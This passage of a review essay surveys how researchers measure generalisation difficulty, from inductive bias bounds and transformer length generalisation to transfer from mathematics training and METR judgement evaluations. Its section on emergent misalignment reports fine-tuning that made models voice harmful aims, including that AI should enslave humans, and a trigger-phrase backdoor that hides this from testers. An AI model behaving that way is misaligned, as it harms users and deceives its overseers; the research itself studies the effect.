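A more serious problem is that the measure treats every rule in the hypothesis space as equally likely, so it does not depend on whether the true rule is simple. Boopathy and colleagues also applied it to a version of ImageNet in which the right answer is always zero. With the original hypothesis space, this trivial task needed exactly as many bits as the real one, and so did a version with a randomly chosen target function. In effect, the measure mostly reflects the size of the input space. It also distinguishes poorly between learners. On ImageNet, a simple linear classifier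 scores 84% as much inductive bias as the best vision transformer considered (2.063 against 2.461 × 10⁴¹ bits).

The 2023 figures are upper bounds, and the paper presents them as a guide to trends. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, estimated the quantity more directly. They trained many copies of a neural network on the same data from different random starting points and measured each copy's error on the test cases. They then fitted a curve to the spread of errors to estimate how rarely a copy would reach the target. They did the same with kernel methods, which predict from similarity to the training examples. The table compares the results in bits.

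| Benchmark | Upper bound, 2023 | Kernel methods, 2024 | Neural networks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (unfamiliar letters; 20 at a time in 2023, 5 in 2024) | 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The figure for MNIST fell from ten million billion to 38. Part of the drop came from replacing a bound with an estimate, and part from starting with a hypothesis space that suits images much better. The order of the benchmarks is the same in every column, which is reassuring, but the gaps between them vary. CIFAR-10 is barely harder than MNIST for kernel methods, but almost nine times as hard for neural networks.

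The new estimates also rely on extrapolation. A value of 37.6 bits means that about one trained network in 200 billion would reach the target error. Nobody can train that many, so the figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond the data.

### Bounding the error on new data

In a practical setting, users may care less about the difficulty of a generalisation than about how many mistakes to expect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on that number. In one of their examples, a company trains a spam filter on the email of its current users and wants to know how it will do for a new user, whose email is different. Leaving out an allowance for the limited size of the samples, their bound is

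error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

The distance d depends on the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on the old data and at some rate on the new. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that a single classifier from the set can have on both users' data, adding its error on the old data to its error on the new.

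The proof compares the filter with that best classifier, h*. On the new data, the filter can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often on the new data than on the old. On the old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these limits gives the bound.

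If the filter makes mistakes on 2% of the old email, ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, it will make mistakes on at most 15% of the new user's email. This result is useful because the company can estimate d before the new user has marked any messages as spam, using only samples of email from both sources and a classifier trained to tell them apart. The more easily the classifier tells them apart, the larger d is.

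This is also the main weakness, because d reflects any difference that the classifiers can detect, relevant or not. Every message to the new user contains that user's address, which has nothing to do with spam, but a classifier that can read the address will separate the two sets perfectly. Then ½d is 100%, and the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees only that the error will not exceed 100%.

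*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a small distance is not enough either. Two users might receive identical email but label 30% of it differently, as spam or not spam. The distance would be zero, but λ would be at least 30% because no filter can satisfy both users on those emails. Measuring λ requires labels from the new user, which the company doesn't have.

These difficulties are worse for neural networks. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviews 25 bounds of this general type and reports that none of the papers proposing them computed the whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson judged Ben-David and colleagues' bound intractable for neural networks because computing it requires searching all pairs of networks. An incomplete search would underestimate the distance,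 so the result would no longer be a guarantee.

Breitholtz and Johansson computed four other bounds, two of them adapted from earlier work, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. All four were vacuous at first. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to choose a good starting point for the network, then measured how far the rest of training moved it. But they had chosen favourable conditions, in which the right label for an image never changed between the old and new data, and every kind of image in the new data also appeared in the old.

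### A tighter bound with one assumption

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, got better results by giving up the search over all pairs. They keep the classifier they want to evaluate and train a second one, the "critic", to agree with it on the old data and disagree with it on the new. The critic has to be simple: it can only draw linear boundaries through the features that the original network has learned. Again leaving out the allowance for sample size, the bound is

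error on new data ≤ error on old data + (disagreement with the critic on new data − disagreement on old data)

If no simple critic can agree with the classifier on the old data and disagree widely with it on the new, the classifier is probably not much less accurate on the new data. This assumes that, from the old data to the new, the classifier's disagreement with the true labels grows no more than its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg note that no bound on the error is possible without some assumption. Across many image benchmarks their bound held almost every time, and it remained informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Methods that predict accuracy on new data without bounding the error were good on average but tended to overestimate it, especially when the data had changed a lot.

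Training a critic for this method requires a smooth substitute for the count of disagreements, because the count jumps between whole numbers. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) weakened the theory behind the method by proving, in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, that the existing substitutes can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. Their own substitute found a more hostile critic in almost 80% of the cases they tested. Some of the earlier bounds were therefore probably too low, although they seldom failed in practice.

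### Applying the measures to a frontier model

None of these measures can yet say how hard an invented board game would be for a leading language model.

Chollet's ratio requires the shortest program that plays the game well. Nobody has such a program for a newly invented game, and Kolmogorov complexity can only be approximated. An evaluator could use the shortest known programs instead, but the resulting estimate could be too high or too low. If the true lengths are 20 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.2. Known programs of 60 and 120 bits would give 0.5, while programs of 30 and 300 bits would give 0.1.

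The evaluator would also have to decide whether to count pre-training as part of the model's initial state or as experience. In the earlier example, 15 bits of built-in knowledge reduced a learner's score from 0.2 to 0.05. If those bits came from pre-training and the evaluator counted them as experience, the learner would score 0.2, provided that the pre-training text did not change the shortest program that fits the game's own training cases. Outsiders cannot tell how much a model knew beforehand because they cannot see its training data.

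Secrecy also prevents outsiders from using the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which needs a sample of the training data. A developer has that sample but would gain little from the bound. A classifier could easily tell transcripts of one new game from ordinary web pages and books, so the measured distance between the two would be close to its maximum. The bounds also assume a fixed list of labels, as in spam filtering. It is unclear what counts as a disagreement between two systems that write essays or business plans.

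Researchers can estimate inductive bias complexity without finding the shortest program, but the result depends entirely on the hypothesis space, and nobody knows which space describes a large language model. Applying the 2024 method to a frontier model would require training it many times from different starting points, which is far too expensive. An evaluator who doesn't know the model's inductive bias is like someone who sees a learner label five of the eight strings correctly but cannot tell whether it is counting ones or reading the first digit. Researchers can investigate inductive bias in smaller models by choosing the training data themselves and testing on cases that differ from it in a known way.

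## What controlled experiments show about easy and hard generalisation

A researcher who trains a small model from scratch can choose every example, then change one feature of the test cases at a time and see where the model starts to fail.

### Longer inputs

Length is the easiest feature to vary. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses a small programming language, RASP-L, to describe the rules that a transformer can easily represent. Each line of code corresponds to at most one layer. RASP-L has no loops, because the number of layers does not grow with the text, and it allows almost no arithmetic on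 token positions.

"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" (Zhou et al., 2023) conjectures that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably handle longer ones if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length. The task must have a short solution in RASP-L, a programming language based on the operations transformers can perform. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training cases.

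Like Chollet's ratio, the conjecture relies on shortest programs, but it measures their length in RASP-L, a language suited to the learner. Ordinary addition is awkward to write in RASP-L, even though it made long sums look trivial on Chollet's ratio.

Zhou and colleagues could write short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol in a string, sorting, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. Transformers trained on these tasks generalised to longer inputs. After training on counts of up to 50 numbers, a model was almost perfect on counts of 100. Zhou and colleagues could not write short programs for addition, parity or copying a string with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, the models did no better than chance on examples just five tokens longer than any in training.

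The parity task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method is to keep a running answer and flip it at every 1, but this takes as many steps as there are digits, and the transformer has a fixed number of layers. Addition is awkward because carries move from right to left while the model writes the leftmost digit first. To write the first digit of the answer to 381 + 619 = 1000, the model must already have computed every carry. It must also match up the digits of the two numbers by position.

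Failures are easy to explain after the fact, so the better evidence comes from changes that Zhou and colleagues designed to make the programs shorter. They labelled each digit with a letter and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9". Once the training sums exceeded 40 digits, most models solved 50-digit sums perfectly, even with the longest possible chains of carries. None did when the digits were labelled but the answer was in its normal order. For parity, they trained models to write down the running answer after each 1. All models trained this way on strings of up to 40 digits were perfect at 50. These written intermediate steps are called a scratchpad or chain of thought, and they do not always help. A scratchpad for finding the most common symbol seemed natural to people but needed a longer RASP-L program, and it made the models worse.

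The conjecture does not predict how far a model will extend a rule. It is also hard to apply, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Later researchers addressed this with C-RASP, a related language built around counting, in which they can prove that no program exists for some tasks.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, such as all strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa. The researchers trained small transformers to track the machine's state for 125 of these languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length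 for languages with a C-RASP program, but collapsed soon after 50 symbols for the rest.

A C-RASP program can recognise strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, but no such program can recognise strings built from ab and aabb. Few people would guess from looking at the two languages that the second is much harder to extend. The difference arises roughly because C-RASP programs can count symbols but cannot check which symbol came just before. A program can keep separate counts of ab and bbaa because they end in different letters, but it cannot separate ab from aabb by counting because both end in b.

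These results have limits. Yang and colleagues removed the usual information about token positions from their models. Their main results give the best of up to five successful training runs for each language, so they show what a transformer can learn, which may be more than it usually learns. The predictions are also specific to the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, a 2024 paper, reports that transformers that reuse the same layers more times on harder inputs generalise better than standard ones to longer copying, parity and addition problems.

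### Answers that depend on the whole input

Some tasks are hard for a transformer even at the lengths it trains on. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a measure of this difficulty called the globality degree. Suppose that someone already knows how often each token occurs in the input. The globality degree is the smallest number of tokens that this person must also look at to learn anything useful about the answer. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

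I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ for some constant c

where X[S] is the tokens at those positions, P is the frequency of each token, Y is the answer and n is the length of the input. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the first two reveal about the third.

The main example is a puzzle about loops. The model receives a list of links between 2n points and must say whether two given points are connected. The links form either one large loop or two loops of n points each. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights could not learn the puzzle within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

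Easier examples would have hidden the problem. When Abbe and colleagues drew 24 links at random among 24 points, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Further tests suggested it was using a shortcut, such as guessing that points with many links are connected.

They conjectured that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as inputs grow. They proved one direction, that high globality prevents learning, for a variant of the loop puzzle under technical assumptions.

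A scratchpad can lower the globality. If the model writes out the path around the loop one point at a time, each step has a globality of only 3, and transformers learned the puzzle easily. But low globality did not make the method extend to longer paths. A model trained on paths of six steps failed on paths of twelve, although the number of points and links was the same. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by letting the model see only the question and its most recent step. Models then generalised from 30 digits to between 50 and 55 on parity, and from 10 digits to 18 on addition, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural layout.

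Later work supports the importance of intermediate steps more than it supports globality as a measure. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that parity over a whole string has low globality, because the number of 1s determines the answer. Yet transformers have great trouble learning it. The proofs also assume that each token can draw on both earlier and later tokens, which standard language models do not allow. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) still describes the general claim as a conjecture. It proves a favourable guarantee for learning parity with intermediate steps and a much weaker one without them.

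*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that models trained to write intermediate steps solved parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased those steps. Models that wrote no steps also solved it in 15 of 18 runs when given dense supervision (training targets beyond the final answer). Part of parity's difficulty therefore comes from the training method.

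### Harder problems

Exam questions can differ in difficulty without differing in length. Studies of transfer between easy and hard questions have produced conflicting results, which Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that training only on easy tasks could beat training on all tasks. Two other groups found hard examples more useful, and a third found that training worked best when the training and test questions were about equally hard.

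Kordi and colleagues suspected that human judgements of difficulty had caused some of the confusion. They collected published results for more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and used an item-response model to estimate how hard each question was for those models. After dividing each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, they applied supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to reproduce given answers, to seven models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. In each run, they trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine.

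Training helped models most on questions about as hard as the ones they were trained on, and generally helped less the easier or harder the test questions were by comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions improved on the groups closest in difficulty but did badly on the harder half. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made a model worse at easy ones. On a set of school science questions, training on any one difficulty group made almost no difference to performance on the others.

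The difficulty estimates bore little relation to human ones. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in the MATH benchmark. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 in another.

This may explain some of the strong transfer in earlier studies. If human labels poorly predict which questions are hard for models, then "easy" and "hard" training sets contain a similar mix of difficulty for a model, and training on either should give similar results. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues used model-based measures as well as human ones. The limited transfer may also be partly due to small training sets. One benchmark has only 756 questions, so a model trained on a tenth of it saw about 76.

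Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found much stronger transfer by defining difficulty differently, as the number of reasoning steps in a problem. They generated arithmetic word problems, trained models on those with one to five steps using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, and tested them on problems with six to eighteen steps. The table shows accuracy on the harder problems for two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models.

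| Steps in the problem | 1 billion weights, before training | After | 3 billion weights, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16% | 87% | 70% | 98% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 62% | 94% |
| 11 or more | 3% | 27% | 44% | 87% |

The study was mainly designed to test curricula, which present training examples in order of difficulty. Mordig and colleagues tried easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed orders on two kinds of arithmetic problem and on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. No order was consistently better than a random one. With an easy-to-hard curriculum, for example, the smaller model in the table scored 28% on the longest problems, compared with 27% with random order.

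The training method mattered far more. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on the harder problems if the model had some initial ability. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions helped less, and on some tasks it made models worse at the harder problems.

Mordig and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of Kordi and colleagues, who used only supervised fine-tuning. The two studies also differ in what makes a problem harder. An eight-step word problem needs more steps than a five-step one, but they are the same kind of step. A harder question on an academic test may need a fact or method that appears in no easier question, so practice on easier questions cannot teach it.

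### New combinations

A test case may also combine familiar operations in an unfamiliar way. Zhao, Tan and colleagues studied this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), using two operations on strings of letters. F1 shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. F1 turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 then turns NCCY into CCYN. The models learned to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

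On combinations from the training data, every response was correct. When the models had practised the operations but not the combination, only 0.01% were. When the test included an operation missing from the training data, none were. These figures count a response as correct only if both the intermediate string and the answer are right, and scoring the two separately gives a different impression.

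| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 then F1, F1 then F2, F2 then F1 | F2 then F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 then F2, F2 then F1, F2 then F2 | F1 then F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 then F2 | F2 then F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 then F1 | F1 then F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the order of the operations doesn't affect the result, so a model that repeats the procedure from training gets the right answer through the wrong steps. An evaluator who checked only answers would report perfect generalisation, while one who checked the whole response would report total failure.

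Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The failures are real, but the training data had very little variety. With only three combinations in the data, a model can learn a separate procedure for each instead of two operations that it can recombine. The models also learned the new combination once examples of it made up just 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, which suggests that they already had most of what they needed.

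The same caution applies to their tests of length. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or removing letters to get back to four. Zhou and colleagues had already found that models trained to count on sequences of a single length did not generalise to other lengths at all. To test format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question, and insertions reduced performance the most. However, deleting a letter from a four-letter string also shortens it to three letters, so this test does not fully separate format from length.

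The study is unusual in proposing a separate measure for each kind of change. For a change of task, it adds up the new ingredients:

novelty = α × (letters in unfamiliar positions) + β × (unfamiliar operations) + γ × (1 if the combination is new, otherwise 0)

For a change of length, it gives a formula for the error rate:

error = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀) × (1 − e^(−(L − L₀)² / 2σ²))

where L₀ is the training length, L is the test length, ε₀ is the error rate at the training length, and σ sets how quickly the error grows. The change of format is one minus the similarity between the test question and the most similar training question, after a program has converted both into lists of numbers.

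These formulas show which changes matter but not how much. Someone has to choose α, β and γ, and σ comes from fitting a curve to test results. σ must also differ greatly between tasks, since counting extended from 50 to 100 while addition failed within five tokens.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that success falls exponentially once novelty passes a threshold. The proof assumes that each new ingredient multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, which is nearly the same as its conclusion. The threshold is the logarithm of the success rate on familiar tasks, divided by a positive constant. A success rate cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm is never above zero. The threshold is therefore never above zero either, and has no effect.

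### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments studied models far smaller than the ones people use. A large model has more layers and has trained on billions of tokens of varied text, so it may have learned methods that a small model never learns from a single task. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Born a Transformer*, using copying and finding a token next to a given one.

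Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It stayed perfect on all the tasks that can be written as programs in a version of the C-RASP programming language that includes positions, but got worse on all the others, so pre-training had not removed this limit on generalising to longer inputs.

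They also asked larger Llama and Qwen models, with up to 70 billion weights and no fine-tuning, to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled pseudo-Latin. Almost all the mistakes began at tokens that appeared more than once, followed by different tokens. This matches the theory, under which copying with repeated symbols is hard to extend to longer strings. On strings of up to 50 tokens, though, the largest models copied repeated symbols almost perfectly, so a user might never notice the limit.

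Pre-training also made the models better at finding the token after a given one than the token before it, although C-RASP predicts that the two tasks are equally hard. Fine-tuning mostly removed the difference. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that ordinary text gives a model more practice in looking forwards.

Zhao and colleagues saw similar declines when they fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion weights on their letter strings. So the objection doesn't justify dismissing small-model results in general, but it is still reasonable when applied to the frontier models of December 2026. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only one size of model, and they acknowledge that a model trained on very long texts may rarely receive an input longer than those in its training data. A model with tools can also run a short program to add or copy. The experiments are better evidence of what a transformer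 can do unaided than of the limits of a complete AI system.

### What depends on the definition of difficulty

Models usually did best on cases close to their training data, but performance fell with distance at such different rates that distance alone predicts little. Varied training data consistently helped. Models trained on one length or a few combinations tended to learn methods that worked only on those cases. Zhou and colleagues got even normal-order addition to generalise to longer numbers by training on sums with a wide range of carries. Intermediate steps helped when each step was simple for a transformer and the method did not depend on the total number of steps.

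Findings on transfer from easy to hard problems are much less consistent. Transfer was strong when harder problems had more steps of the same kind and models were trained with rewards, but weak when difficulty was measured by other models' results and training used set answers. Studies that defined difficulty partly or wholly by human ratings reached conflicting conclusions. None of these studies tested all three definitions of difficulty with both training methods, so we can't yet say how much of the disagreement comes from the definition.

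The C-RASP procedure comes closest to what Ruthenis wanted for his board-game test, because it sorts tasks into easy and hard before anyone trains a model. In principle it could apply to tracking the pieces in a game, since a finite board has a finite number of positions. But a game as complex as chess has far too many positions for it to handle, and tracking the pieces is only a small part of playing well.

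## Where the training of large language models carries over

Developers train large language models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and hope that the improvement spreads to other work. Unlike a small transformer trained only on addition, a large language model already has many other abilities when this training begins, and practice in one subject can improve or damage them.

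### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 openly available models that did very well on recent mathematics benchmarks. They also gave these models science questions, coding, planning and logic problems, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. To compare the models they used a ratio, the Transferability Index:

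transferability = (average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100%

Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and its score on other tasks from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%. The index is then 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks. A drawback of using percentage gains is that a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as a rise from 45% to 90%.

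Some models carried their gains in mathematics over to other subjects and some did not. Comparing them could not show why, because their developers had used different data and methods. Huan and colleagues therefore trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, also improved the model in other subjects. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions improved its mathematics but often weakened its general abilities. Reinforcement learning also did better in Mordig and colleagues' 2026 experiments on longer word problems, although these tested harder problems of the same kind, not new subjects.

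Chu, Zhai and colleagues tested something closer to Ruthenis's board game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Their model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. The gain of 3.5 percentage points is small, given that a person would understand the new rule from a one-sentence explanation.

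One explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the probability that one version of the model gives to an answer y, q(y) is the probability that the other version gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If training has changed nothing, D is zero. They found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of everything else. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which are answers it already considered fairly likely. Worked solutions by another author may be ones that it would almost never have produced, and imitating them can move it a long way.

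They checked this on a small network that classified handwritten digits. They constructed training answers that solved the new task while diverging as little as possible from the original model, then trained the network on those answers with ordinary supervised learning. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. So the advantage seems to come from staying close to the original model, and rewards are just one way to do that.

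This is a better explanation of what a model keeps than of what it gains. A model that barely changes will still be able to plan, but that doesn't explain why practising mathematics should make it plan better. Perhaps the same habits, such as checking intermediate results, help with both. If so, transfer should be strong wherever those habits help and weak where a task depends on knowledge. Nobody has a measure of shared habits that would let us predict transfer this way.

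Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a frontier model's gains in a subject come from transfer. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that AI generalises from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that are harder to check. One of his examples is a benchmark of realistic legal work on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. This is rapid progress, but the developer may have trained the later model directly on legal work, in which case the result would be little evidence of transfer from mathematics or code.

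### From insecure code to general character

Training can also carry over in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

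In one of the study's controls, training on secure code had no such effect, so programming practice was not the cause. Another control kept the assistant's insecure code the same but had the user explain that it was for a class on computer security. That model did not become misaligned either. The two insecure-code versions differed in whether writing the code amounted to deceiving someone. A measure of distance based only on the assistant's code would have missed this difference.

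Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model was more likely to refuse such requests, yet more likely to volunteer something malicious in reply to a harmless question, so its training had not simply removed its safeguards. In a further experiment, they trained a model on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and looked normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

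Experts on this subject did not foresee the result when the researchers asked them, before publication, to predict the outcomes of such experiments. They knew what the training data contained and how fine-tuning works, but they lacked a way to work out which unrelated behaviour would change. Ruthenis said the same thing was missing when he withdrew his test.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code, and in models with as few as half a billion weights. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Misaligned answers reached about 40% in some models.

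It is still unclear why the effects of training spread so far. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to be harmful in general. Both rules fit the training data, so only the model's inductive bias can determine which one it learns, as with the binary strings that Boopathy and colleagues' measure counts.

In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues first checked that the model could learn the narrow rule. During training, they penalised the model, again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whenever its answers on other subjects moved away from the original model's. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects. They could represent the narrow and general solutions each as a vector, a list of numbers added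 to the model's internal signals, and compare the two.

They compared efficiency by measuring how well each vector fitted the training data at a given length. The general vector fitted better, so it could reach the same fit with a smaller change to the model. They compared stability by adding random noise to each vector, and the narrow vector's fit deteriorated faster. When they removed the extra penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the general one. Finally, they added each vector to a model processing ordinary text of the kind used in pre-training. The general vector changed the model's predictions more, which suggests that pre-training had already given the model a use for that distinction.

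Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reached a compatible explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found an internal pattern that is active when a model processes text by or about malicious characters, and the strength of this pattern controlled how misaligned the model became. Stories, arguments and news reports contain many such characters, and a model that predicts text well has to represent them. Fine-tuning on flawed code may only strengthen a character the model already represents. That would also explain why a few hundred harmless examples were enough to largely restore the models' behaviour.

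On this account, "be harmful" is a simpler rule for the model than "be harmful when the subject is medicine", because the second needs an extra condition. But predictions based on simplicity were wrong about extending addition to longer numbers. The relevant kind of simplicity seems to depend on what the particular model already represents. After pre-training, a language model apparently has a ready concept of a villain but no such procedure for carrying digits.

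Soligo and colleagues' quantities are among the few that explain the direction of generalisation in a large pre-trained model, but researchers can't yet use them to predict it. To compare two solutions, they first have to think of both, then train a model to adopt each. In the case of emergent misalignment, Soligo and colleagues knew the surprising solution because Betley and colleagues had already found it by accident.

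### From checkable tasks to judgement

It may take years to learn whether a research project was worth starting, and people may still disagree about it then. AI research requires this kind of judgement as well as skill at verifiable tasks, so the speed of progress depends heavily on how far training on verifiable tasks also improves judgement.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, is best known for its chart of time horizons, which is based mainly on tasks with clear criteria for success. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), included judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models rated arguments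 less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

According to the same article, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The two findings are compatible only if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff. In that case the models have improved, but the standard is fairly low.

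METR's tests of individual models show a similar gap. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. In November, METR reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real work assigned by employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

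Todd objects that critics confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. His main example is LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand conceptual arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, assembled by the non-profit Redwood Research. Experts and models score each argument, and researchers compare their scores. METR used LMCA in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. Todd extrapolates the trend since 2023 to predict that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. His distinction is fair, and he may be right about this test. But he accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities. Some of his other evidence, such as spending on legal AI and sales of partly AI-written books, shows how much people use AI, not how good its judgement is.

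### Experiments on a fixed problem

The strongest result for AI judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The paper defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two. The model receives a fixed problem in AI research and proposes an experiment. A separate coding agent runs the experiment and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming. Each run ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

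The score, called a multiplier, is the expert's computing time divided by the model's, so a model that reaches the expert's result in half the computing time scores 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which means it needed about 43% as much computing time as the best human attempts. With only eight tasks, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15, barely ahead of the experts, to 4.37.

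The study also shows how much an estimate of speed can depend on the unit. Measured by the multiplier, frontier models' taste doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3.0 months from then on. Measured by the final score on the tasks, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

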